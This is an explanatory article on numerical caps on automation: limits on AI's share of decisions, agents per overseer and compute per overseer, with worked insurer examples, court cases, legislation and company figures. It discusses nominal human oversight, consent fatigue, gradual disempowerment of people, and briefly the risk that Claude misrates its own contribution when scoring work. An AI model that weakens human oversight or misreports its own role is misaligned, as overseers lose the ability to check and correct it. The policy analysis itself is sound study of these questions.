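# Numerical limits on automation: capping AI's share of decisions, the number of AI agents, and the machines each person may oversee

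## What a numerical limit on automation is and what it is meant to protect

A numerical limit on automation, or cap, is a rule that puts a number on the most that machines may do in some setting. It can limit AI's share of decisions, the number of AI agents per person responsible for them, or the amount of computing per person supervising it. A few such rules exist, including China's limit on the number of robotaxis per remote operator. Caps on AI agents and AI decisions are mainly proposals so far, and their proponents have quite different goals.

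A cap on automation limits delegation, which means letting a machine settle a matter that a person would otherwise settle. An insurer delegates when its software approves claims and sends out the money. Software that only sorts claims for a clerk to decide does not meet this definition, though the distinction matters little if the clerk always agrees with the sorting. The machine is often an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system. An overseer is a person with the duty and the power to check, stop or reverse what the machine does. Oversight is nominal when it is formally in place but could not change the outcome, as when a clerk sees claims only after the payment has gone and cannot recall it. The unit of a cap is the thing it counts, such as a decision, an agent, a vehicle or a token (the small piece of text,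 often part of a word, in which language models read and write).

Whoever writes a cap on automation has to choose which layer of delegation it covers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI testing group Apollo Research, separates doing work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. It "leads" 26% of AI research and development, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve. People still make the final decisions on matters such as releasing a model. Staff read about 50 transcripts a week out of some 100,000 that automated monitors flag, from a total of probably 50 million or more. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, a 50% cap on AI's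 share would have been broken long ago for writing code but comfortably met for leading research.

### Three families of limit

A share cap limits the fraction of decisions, work or output that comes from AI, either in one firm or across a whole economy. Legislators often write the same idea without a number. The No Robot Bosses Act, a bill in the *AI Accountability Agenda* of US Senator Markey's office, would forbid employers from "primarily relying" on automated systems when they hire, fire or promote. A court would have to decide whether an employer who follows the software in 60% of cases is "primarily relying" on it.

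Other proposals limit the number of agents per accountable person. This overseer ratio is always written with the machines first, as in "ten agents per person". The management writer Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants large swarms outlawed and thinks a person can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents. The legal concern behind such ratios is accountability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the person legally responsible for them, even when that person has only one agent, and that the problem becomes acute when one person answers for many. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

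The remaining kind of limit caps inference compute, the computation that runs a trained model rather than trains it, for each overseer. A rule might allow a fixed number of tokens per overseer on duty. This is attractive because nobody has to decide what counts as one agent or one decision, and the records exist. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects AI companies to track their compute meticulously, because they have to manage costs and plan data centres, and says the main difficulty is sorting that compute by use.

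### Why participation might matter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for keeping people involved. It describes a world with no dramatic failure, in which no AI system seizes power and each does roughly what its owner asked.

They start by observing that the economy, culture and the state mostly produce what people want, and they give two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. People also steer them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Someone can buy a coffee because an employer needs her work and pays her for it. A government that depends on taxes needs productive citizens, and its police are people who may refuse an order.

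When AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their implicit influence without anyone deciding to take it away. Explicit influence then weakens too, because unions lose leverage once employers have an AI alternative, and consumers have less to spend. Competition drives the process, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that does not. The systems also don't reliably correct each other. If a state taxes AI profits and gives the money to citizens, for example, it restores their incomes but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process ends with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly for good.

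Nobody has measured this chain of mechanisms, though it has historical parallels. One of the main ones is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so can ignore its citizens. Norway complicates the parallel because it has had oil money for half a century and remains a democracy, although it had democracy and an income tax first. That may suggest institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, which would make the timing of any limit important.

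Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI autonomy among their remedies, but they expect them to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. They also list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Their paper therefore gives a reason for a cap but no figure for it. That gap remains even where others recommend thresholds for human participation, as Moon and Boudreaux (2026) do in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*.

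### Four premises

To get from this worry to a cap, one has to accept four further claims:

1. People keep control only while they take part.
2. Someone can count how much they take part.
3. Outsiders can check the count.
4. A number binds rivals equally.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people must participate to keep control. The main doubt about this claim, raised in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), is that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority. On that view, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it, and dependence alone amounts to neither. If that is right, a cap should protect people's ability to reverse delegation, and limiting how much they delegate is only a proxy for that.

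AI systems are hard to count, even when each decision leaves a log entry with a name on it. They can copy, split, merge and swarm, as *How to Count AIs* points out, and what looks like a single agent is often an ensemble of several models. The volume of AI output also distorts the count. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that when OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, the agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. They conclude that any ratio of human to AI activity will from now on be inflated and a poor indicator of who is in charge.

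Outsiders could most plausibly check limits on compute, which needs chips, buildings and electricity. The main doubt is that companies now report what they have delegated to AI voluntarily and sporadically, and each uses its own measure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware.

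A numerical cap appeals to a firm that would like to keep its staff but fears that a competitor will undercut it, because a common cap lets both firms keep their staff. But a cap binds only those who adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries hold back on automation and others do not, the strongest economies may end up being those whose people have the least power.

A given cap can satisfy one of these claims but not another. For example, a limit on compute is easy to check but does little to ensure that people participate, since a token count doesn't show whether anyone read the tokens.

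### A ceiling on agency itself

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting the agency of AI systems rather than the amount of delegation. It defines agency, separately from intelligence, along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking, and goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

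Boddy and Joseph would measure each dimension of a model's agency with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off the model's internal activity. An operator would set a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension, using controls they call "agency sliders". Software would then add a correction to the internal activity and adjust its size until a second probe, used only for measurement, showed the target value. Regulators could cap agency at lower levels in sensitive industries and, for dangers to society at large, set an absolute ceiling beyond which nobody may develop or deploy a system. Boddy and Joseph compare these limits to emission standards and to proposed caps on training compute.

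The paper reports no experiment and says that the approach still needs empirical validation. The approach builds on earlier work that read and altered a chatbot's internal representation of its user, such as the user's age or education. Persistence appears only over many steps and may have no internal marker that is as easy to read. Even a perfect probe would not limit how much work is delegated. An insurer could let a thousand agents settle every claim while each agent stayed well under the ceiling.

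### Four aims, and an insurer

An invented insurer shows how the right number depends on what the cap is for. It settles 100,000 claims a month.

| Claim size | Claims a month | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 90,000 | $18 million |
| $5,000 | 9,000 | $45 million |
| $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 million |

Its 20 reviewers have 150 hours of review time each, 3,000 hours in all, which comes to 1.8 minutes per claim.

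**Catching individual errors.** The number that matters here is review time per claim. If software settles the $200 claims alone, the reviewers have 18 minutes for each of the other 10,000. If they must approve every claim, they have 1.8 minutes for each and will probably start approving claims without reading them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this consent fatigue and describes a user with dozens of agents who faces thousands of decisions a day and begins to approve requests by reflex. A strict cap on AI's share of decisions could make matters worse. If the law required people to settle half the claims themselves, they would have 3.6 minutes for each and no time to check the machine's half.

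Small claims still need some attention because errors add up. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine for a month. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money. Software that overpaid each $200 claim by $20 would cost the insurer $1.8 million a month, and a reviewer who saw only the large claims would not notice.

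**Keeping the ability to take work back.** This calls for a floor under human practice. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human skill H and the delegated share of tasks D, both between 0 and 1. Leaving out a tiny term for relearning from scratch, their equation for the change in skill is

dH/dt = αH(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where α is the rate at which people learn from the tasks they still do and β the rate at which they forget. In their simulations a rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline. They fit the forgetting rate to cases such as a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, whose detection of precancerous growths fell by 21%, relative to its earlier level, after 12 weeks of AI-assisted work.

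The 20% figure is uncertain. Setting the equation to zero shows that skill settles above zero only if people keep more than β/(α + β) of the tasks. With the rates that Park and colleagues fitted to school mathematics scores in 15 countries (α = 0.013 for learning, β = 0.004 for forgetting), the minimum is about 24%, and it ranges from about 10% to 33% across their margin of error for the learning rate. They also acknowledge that they fitted each single skill to one observation, which leaves no data to test the fit. The model is still useful for showing that the minimum depends on how quickly a particular skill fades. The insurer also needs enough reviewers, because if its AI failed tomorrow, 20 skilled reviewers would have only 1.8 minutes per claim.

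**Workers' bargaining power** depends on how much of the business stops when they stop working. Under a 90% share cap, AI may settle nine claims for every one that people settle. If the reviewers strike and settle none, AI may settle none either, and the insurer cannot lawfully pay anybody. A cap of 90,000 claims a month would allow the same amount of automation in a normal month, but it would let the software settle every small claim throughout the strike. The share cap does less to protect jobs, because the insurer could give its staff 10,000 of the $200 claims and automate everything else. At two minutes a claim, that is 333 hours of work, enough for two or three of the 20 reviewers. To protect jobs, a union would do better to ask for a limit set in hours of work.

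**Slowing the pace.** In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI industry to slow down, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*. A cap on the insurer's claims would do little for that aim, which concerns the laboratories. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the compute a laboratory uses to serve customers from what it uses for safety and for advancing its models, and a cap meant to slow the pace has to limit the compute used for advancing models.

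In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the pace of progress at a given level of capability rises with the square root of research compute, so a rule that halves the pace has to cut research compute to a quarter. Total compute in the model also doubles every six months. If the rule fixes research at a quarter of its former share, then after a year the laboratory is using as much research compute as it did before the rule. Progress is then back to the speed that prompted the rule, though still half as fast as it would have been without it.

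## Deciding what counts as one decision

Under all the caps on the invented insurer, one claim counted as one decision. This is convenient, but the work doesn't require it, so whoever writes a share cap has to say where one decision ends and the next begins. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about the closely related question of how many things a person does when she does one thing by doing another.

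### One act or several

Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic example in *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside, because someone has contaminated the water. Anscombe held that he performs one action with four descriptions. Donald Davidson took the same view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), where a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Alvin Goldman disagreed in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), which defines an act as a person's having a certain property at a certain time. Flipping the switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and alerting the prowler are different properties, so on this view the man performs four acts.

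One of Goldman's arguments concerns the word "by". The man turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he does not flip the switch by turning on the light. If these were a single act, the relation ought to hold in both directions or in neither. Defenders of Davidson reply that "by" connects descriptions of an act, and that one description can explain another even when both describe the same act.

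Suppose a reviewer at the insurer clicks "approve" on a $5,000 claim. By clicking she accepts the claim, by accepting it she commits $5,000, and by committing the money she uses up the customer's cover for the year. Anscombe and Davidson would count one act, and Goldman would count four. An audit log could use either count and still be accurate.

Siding with Davidson doesn't settle the count for machines, though. He later argued that a person's most basic actions are all movements of the body, which gives human acts a smallest unit, such as one click. Software has no comparable unit, so an auditor could count each run of a model, each tool it calls or each line of its working. The auditor could instead follow Anscombe and group steps by purpose, but one purpose can serve another. A system may read a form to settle a claim, and settle the claim to clear the backlog after a storm.

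### One claim, from 0% to 89%

Suppose the insurer handles the $5,000 claim, for water damage, in five steps:

1. Software reads the form and the photographs and records what happened.
2. Software checks whether the policy covers it.
3. Software scores the claim for fraud.
4. Software calculates the payment.
5. A reviewer signs.

If only the signature counts as a decision, a person makes the only decision and AI's share is 0%. If every step counts, AI makes four of the five decisions and its share is 80%. If the engineers then split each software step in two, for instance by having one program read the form and another the photographs, AI makes eight of nine decisions and its share rises to 89%, although the software does the same work and the reviewer signs the same page.

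If s software steps are each split into k parts and there are h human steps, AI's share is ks/(ks + h), which approaches 100% as k grows. The insurer can also lower the share by having the reviewer tick five boxes instead of signing once. With the four software steps left unsplit, AI's share then falls to four in nine, or 44%, however fast she ticks them.

The choice of unit also affects how much AI's measured share changes when people do less of the work. If the insurer stops requiring signatures on its 90,000 small claims and lets software release the money, while people go on signing the other 10,000, AI's share rises from 0% to 90% counted by claim, but only from 80% to 98% counted by step (490,000 of 500,000 steps). A regulator who counted steps would see a fairly modest rise even though people had stopped looking at nine claims in ten.

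That seems to favour counting only the signature, but earlier steps shape what the person signs. The blogger benjosaur argues this in *Does the human still make the decision?*, drawing on experience of building AI tools in government. When software sorts thousands of responses to a public consultation into themes, it narrows the range of policies that officials will find reasonable, even if they then choose the policy themselves. benjosaur would exempt steps that involve no judgement, such as forwarding every report of one type to one address, because a person doing them correctly would do the same thing.

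A cap could therefore count only the steps that call for judgement, but a step that looks clerical can still decide the outcome. Reading the form is clerical for most claims. But if the policy covers burst pipes and excludes slow leaks, software that records "slow leak" in step 1 has more or less refused the claim before anyone checks the policy. The insurer would have to examine each claim to know how many decisions it involved.

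### A score and a letter in court

Judges have had to rule on whether a machine's output was a decision, and in two well-known cases they reached opposite results. The European case concerns Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly". The right does not apply where a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The regulation does not define "decision".

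The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide what counts as a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

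The CJEU disagreed. The referring German court had found that banks refuse consumers with poor scores a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 because the score plays a "determining role". The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would escape the duties that come with automated decisions, and the bank would owe OQ an explanation it generally could not give, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

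The ruling in effect shrinks the unit from the whole loan application to the score. The application as a whole could be only partly automated, since a bank received the score and then acted on it, but the score itself was fully automated, so the word "solely" applied. The CJEU left open whether the bank's refusal is a further decision. If it is, one application contains two decisions, and a cap that followed this model might count two when a bank buys its scores but only one when it calculates them itself.

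Whether a score counts as a decision also depends on what its buyers do with it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The same score would presumably not be a decision if lenders gave it little weight. At the insurer, the fraud score in step 3 would count if reviewers refused nearly every claim it flagged. Someone would still have to choose a threshold for "nearly every", and a high rate of agreement can also come from careful reviewers working with accurate software.

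The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter about a tax debt of roughly A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. Mr Pintarich's accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official typed details into a computer template and did not read the letter it generated before it went out. According to the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" estimated interest. Mr Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. In 2016 the office waived only a very small part of the interest.

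All three judges thought the letter most naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt, but two of them held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision generally requires a conclusion reached through a person's mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The official had concluded that Mr Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the trial judge had also looked for deliberation, assessment or analysis and found none. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's High Court later refused to hear a further appeal.

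The third judge, Justice Kerr, would have ruled that the letter bound the office. His test was whether the official acted within the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He warned that the majority's view of how decisions are made may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and pointed to automated share trading and to a statute that lets computer programs make decisions on an agency's behalf.

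If the majority's test applied to every decision, each would need a human mental process. An office that sent all its letters without human thought would then make no automated decisions, and AI's share of its decisions could never rise above 0%, so a share cap would not restrict it. But the majority offered the test as a general statement that might not suit every issue, and a legislature can always provide that a computer's output counts as a decision.

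The judges also disagreed about how many matters the official had to decide. The majority treated extra time and the waiver as separate, each needing its own conclusion. Justice Kerr thought they were intertwined, because the official was dealing with a single request to waive the interest. This disagreement is much like the one between Davidson and Goldman, and up to A$318,000 depended on the answer.

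### Shares inside a single decision

A legislature can avoid some of this by naming the decision it cares about and limiting the machine's part in it. California did so with SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system when deciding to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must corroborate it, and the employer may not use output that the person cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

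In effect, "solely" sets a share of 100%, and "primarily" presumably sets one of more than half. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state bans sole reliance. The statute defines neither term, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over "primarily relies". The meaning matters to employers because, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on human review and notice.

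It is hard to prove that AI's share of a decision is below half without first defining what it is a share of. Suppose a warehouse ranks its staff by a formula that gives a weight of 40% to a productivity score from software and 60% to a supervisor's rating, and dismisses whoever comes last. The software's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points, while the supervisor gives nearly everyone about 70, with a standard deviation of 2. The software then adds a spread of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points to the final mark, and the supervisor adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Statisticians compare the squares of these spreads, so if the two scores are unrelated, the software accounts for 64/(64 + 1.44), or 98%, of the variation in the workers' marks. The employer could therefore honestly report a share of 40% while a dismissed worker honestly claimed 98%.

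Corroboration adds a human step, but perhaps a weak one, since the reviewer may use the same data as the software. An earlier draft required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a committee analysis from the California Legislature. Legislators also narrowed the set of decisions that the law covers, though they kept both adverbs. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that they replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped "deactivation", the usual term for cutting off a gig worker's access to an app.

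The wording of the federal counterpart is less settled. Senators introduced the *No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026, and it went to committee. The sponsor's summary uses the phrase "primarily relying", but Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace* and the privacy group EPIC both describe a ban on relying "predominantly" on automated systems. Biometric Update adds that the bill does not define how much human involvement would be enough. *No Robot Bosses Act of 2025* (2025), a summary of the House version from Representative Bonamici's office, uses "exclusively" instead. An employer might escape a ban on exclusive reliance by having a manager glance at each dismissal, but a ban on predominant reliance should also cover an employer whose software does most of the deciding.

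The problem of the five steps arises with all of these words. If a company dismisses people the way the insurer pays claims, with four software steps and a signature, its reliance on software is 80% if every step counts and 0% if only the signature does.

### Four counting rules on two cases

A cap that covers many decisions must count events that an auditor can find in the records. It could count changes in someone's legal position, people affected, irreversible acts, or commitments of money.

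Two cases help to compare them. In the first, a couple who own their house make the $5,000 claim, which the insurer may approve or refuse. In the second, the portfolio manager of a pension fund with 200,000 members tells a trading algorithm to buy $50 million of one company's shares by the end of the day. The algorithm sends 50,000 orders, cancels 45,000 of them and completes 5,000 trades.

| Counting rule | Claim approved | Claim refused | Share purchase |
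|---|---|---|---|
| One per legal effect | 1 | 0 or 1 | 5,000 |
| One per person affected | 2 | 2 | 200,000 |
| One per irreversible act | 1 | 0 until the time to appeal runs out | 5,000 |
| One per commitment of money | 1 | 0 | 1 or 5,000 |

Counting legal effects suits a cap meant to catch errors against individuals, because the person whose rights change is usually the person who can complain or sue. It also works for the trades, since each completed trade is a contract. It works less well for refusals and delays. A bank that refuses a loan does not change the applicant's legal rights, and in SCHUFA the CJEU relied on Article 22's wider phrase about significantly affecting people. A fraud flag that holds up the couple's payment for two months may change nobody's rights, but the couple may spend those months in a wet house.

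Counting the people affected makes sense if the worry is the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, that machines come to run more and more of people's lives. It also exposes repeated errors. If an engineer changes one threshold and the software then underpays 9,000 claims, this method counts 9,000 automated decisions instead of one. But it is unclear whom to count. The claim affects the couple, perhaps a neighbour whose ceiling is dripping, and, by a fraction of a cent each, every customer who pays premiums. The fund's trades also move the price for other shareholders. Worse, a manager who signs one pricing rule for 90,000 customers would be making 90,000 human decisions, so the insurer might satisfy a 50% cap with a single meeting a year.

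Counting irreversible acts fits a cap meant to preserve people's ability to take work back, and it matches an overseer's job, but the timing is difficult. Suppose the reviewer signs at 3 p.m. and the insurer can recall the money until software releases it at midnight. The software then performs the irreversible act, so AI's share of this approval is 100%, whereas it would be 0% if the signature counted. The cap could credit the release to the last person able to stop it, but that person might have been asleep. If the couple have a year to appeal a refusal, nothing irreversible happens until the year is up, and the decision is then counted on a day when nobody did anything. The fund can always sell its shares again at some loss, so the rule would also need a threshold for calling an act irreversible, say when undoing it costs more than 1% of the sum involved.

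Commitments of money are the easiest to audit, because companies already keep ledgers. They also fit a cap meant to protect workers' bargaining power, since payments are much of what a strike at the insurer would stop. But budgets make the count unreliable. The portfolio manager committed $50 million with one instruction, so AI's share is 0% if only that instruction counts, and 5,000 commitments out of 5,001 if the trades count too. The insurer's board could similarly approve a yearly claims budget and call every payment under it a human decision. Refusals commit no money, so an insurer that automated all its refusals and kept people on approvals would also report an AI share of 0%.

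None of these rules helps much with a cap meant to slow the pace of AI research. An agent that runs an experiment changes nobody's rights, affects no identifiable person, can rerun the experiment, and spends from a budget that someone approved months earlier.

For the insurer, refusals are the worst gap. The simplest fix is to name the outcomes that count, as California's legislators did with discipline and dismissal and as online platforms do when they report the posts they remove. The insurer could count one decision each time it tells a customer what it will pay, including when the answer is nothing. This is close to Justice Kerr's test of what the world would understand as a decision. The approved claim and the refused claim would each count as one decision, however finely the engineers divide the software, though the insurer must still settle who made each one. This unit would not suit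 the pension fund, whose algorithm gives no answers except 5,000 trade confirmations, so a cap on trading would need a different one.

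## Measuring AI's share of decisions, work and output

EU law already requires online platforms to record automated decisions, and they have recorded billions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service that restricts someone's post or account must send that person a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must give the restriction, the facts, the legal or contractual ground and the means of redress, and disclose whether the service used automated means. Online platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

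In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, from 367 platforms. Of these statements, 43% were for fully automated decisions.

A regulator could not safely base a cap on that 43%, partly because one company dominates the figure. Maynard, who republishes the data by month, finds that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, nearly all of them for product listings it has removed. If it filed 70% of statements and Google relabelled those removals from "partly automated" to "fully automated", the EU-wide share could move by up to 70 percentage points even if the other 366 platforms changed nothing.

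The database also omits most of what moderation software does. A platform files a statement when it restricts a post, but not when its software scans a post and leaves it up. The 43% is therefore a share of restrictions, and the share of all moderation decisions could be quite different.

### How platforms fill in the same form

For each statement, a platform records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million statements that eight large social platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' published transparency reports for that period.

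| Platform | Statements in the database | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Its report gives a fairly similar share |
| Facebook and Instagram | None fully automated | Their reports describe extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% partly automated | Its report gives very high levels of solely automated action |
| X | Almost none automated | It handled nearly all of the content on the day users posted it |

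TikTok may really automate more than X does. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cannot have both automated extensively and never automated, and Trujillo and colleagues call X's pattern implausible. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described the mismatch at Meta, which persisted after common reporting templates took effect in July 2025. The European Commission expected these templates to make consistency checks possible.

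The platforms' totals are also inconsistent. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its own terms, but filed only about 170,000 matching statements. For YouTube's advertisements, the two totals are within 2% of each other, but the automated shares differ widely. Trujillo and colleagues express that difference as a Cohen's h of 1.5, where 0 means two proportions are equal. The difference between 54% and 100% would give the same value.

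If the EU had capped fully automated decisions at 50% and enforced the cap from these labels, TikTok would have broken it and Meta would have complied with a score of zero, although Trujillo and colleagues rate TikTok's statements the most complete of the eight. *Automated Transparency* (2024) attributes this to the structure of the database, which leaves platforms a lot of discretion. That discretion does limited harm while the labels are only for information, but a cap would give every platform a reason to use it.

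### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures work rather than single decisions. It is the source of the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The index's scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, wanted a more detailed list of tasks than O*NET, the standard US inventory of about 1,000 occupations. One O*NET task for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rated each from 0 to 5.

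| Level | What AI does | Anthropic's work at this level or above, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example with lookups | Not in the published summary figures |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of a task that a person drives and reviews | Not in the published summary figures |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close human direction | Over 90% |
| 4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
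| 5 | Works alone from start to finish, or nearly so | None |

The company figures come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic would meet a 50% share cap if only work at level 4 counted as AI's, but would far exceed it if level 3 counted too. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August, so AI's share of decisions that month would be about 99% even if staff made ten million.

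The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but a share above a threshold can jump even when the underlying change is moderate. Suppose each piece of work had an exact score on the scale and the scores formed a bell curve. August's figures would put the average at about 3.7, with a standard deviation of about half a level. With the same spread, a share of 1% in February implies an average of about 2.8, so the typical task would have moved up by a little less than one level in six months. That is still fast, and it means a cap on work at level 4 would have looked irrelevant for years and then become urgent within months.

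Anthropic had its own models do the rating from internal records such as Slack messages. Levels 3 and 4 differ in how closely a person directed the work, which a message thread may not show. An engineer who thinks for a day and then types one careful request leaves much the same record as one who types the first thing that comes to mind. Claude may also overrate or underrate its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

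Staff surveys may not be a better measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

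### Shares of code

Code seems easier to measure, since software logs can record where each line came from. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code the company merges at over 80%, and Pistillo and colleagues later put it at more than 90%.

Google's older figures show how much the definition matters. In June 2024 its researchers put AI's share of code at 50%. They divided the number of characters that engineers accepted from autocomplete suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed, leaving out pasted text. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures were evidently based on different measures, and neither is comparable with Anthropic's.

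A high share of AI-written code can also overstate the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

Anthropic also says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, analysed that figure with a model in which work other than coding can limit how many projects engineers finish. If engineers spend half their time on such work and cannot skip any of it, even instant coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects. On those assumptions, most of an eightfold increase must be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

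Together, the two Anthropic figures suggest that AI's share of code could have gone from almost nothing to 80% or 90% without people writing much less code. Suppose an engineer's output was 1, with almost none of it written by AI, and is now 8. If AI writes 80% of the new output, the engineer still writes 1.6, which is more than before. If AI writes 90%, the engineer writes 0.8. This is only a rough check, because the figures may cover different periods and use different counts.

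### The denominator problem

AI's share of decisions can also rise without people making fewer of them. Suppose a company's staff and its AI each make 1,000 decisions a month. A year later the staff still make 1,000 and the AI makes 9,000, so AI's share has risen from 50% to 90%.

AI's share of decisions does not show how many decisions people have lost. Suppose a company's staff and its AI each make 1,000 decisions, and the AI then makes 8,000 more. AI's share rises from 50% to 90%, whether the new decisions are ones nobody made before, such as checking every invoice for fraud instead of a sample, or ones that people at a rival firm made until it lost its customers. If the company instead shrinks until staff and AI make 100 decisions each, AI's share is still 50%, but people make a tenth as many decisions as before.

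If AI's share of decisions is capped at c and people make H decisions, machines can make at most H × c/(1 − c). A 50% cap would therefore force the company to drop the 8,000 new checks or find 8,000 more decisions for its staff to make. Dropping the checks would let fraud through without giving anyone more say. Finding more decisions for staff would be easy if trivial ones counted.

An alternative to capping AI's share is a floor, which requires people to make at least a fixed number of decisions but doesn't limit how many AI makes. (A floor set as a percentage is equivalent to a share cap, since requiring people to make 10% of decisions limits AI to 90%.) For the invented insurer, which normally handles 100,000 claims a month, a 90% cap and a floor of 10,000 human decisions have the same effect until the number of claims changes, when they require different numbers of human decisions.

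| Month | Claims | Human decisions under a 90% cap | Minutes for each | Human decisions under the floor | Minutes for each | AI's share under the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 10,000 | 18 | 10,000 | 18 | 90% |
| After a storm | 300,000 | 30,000 | 6 | 10,000 | 18 | 97% |
| Quiet | 40,000 | 4,000 | 45 | 10,000 | 18 | 75% |

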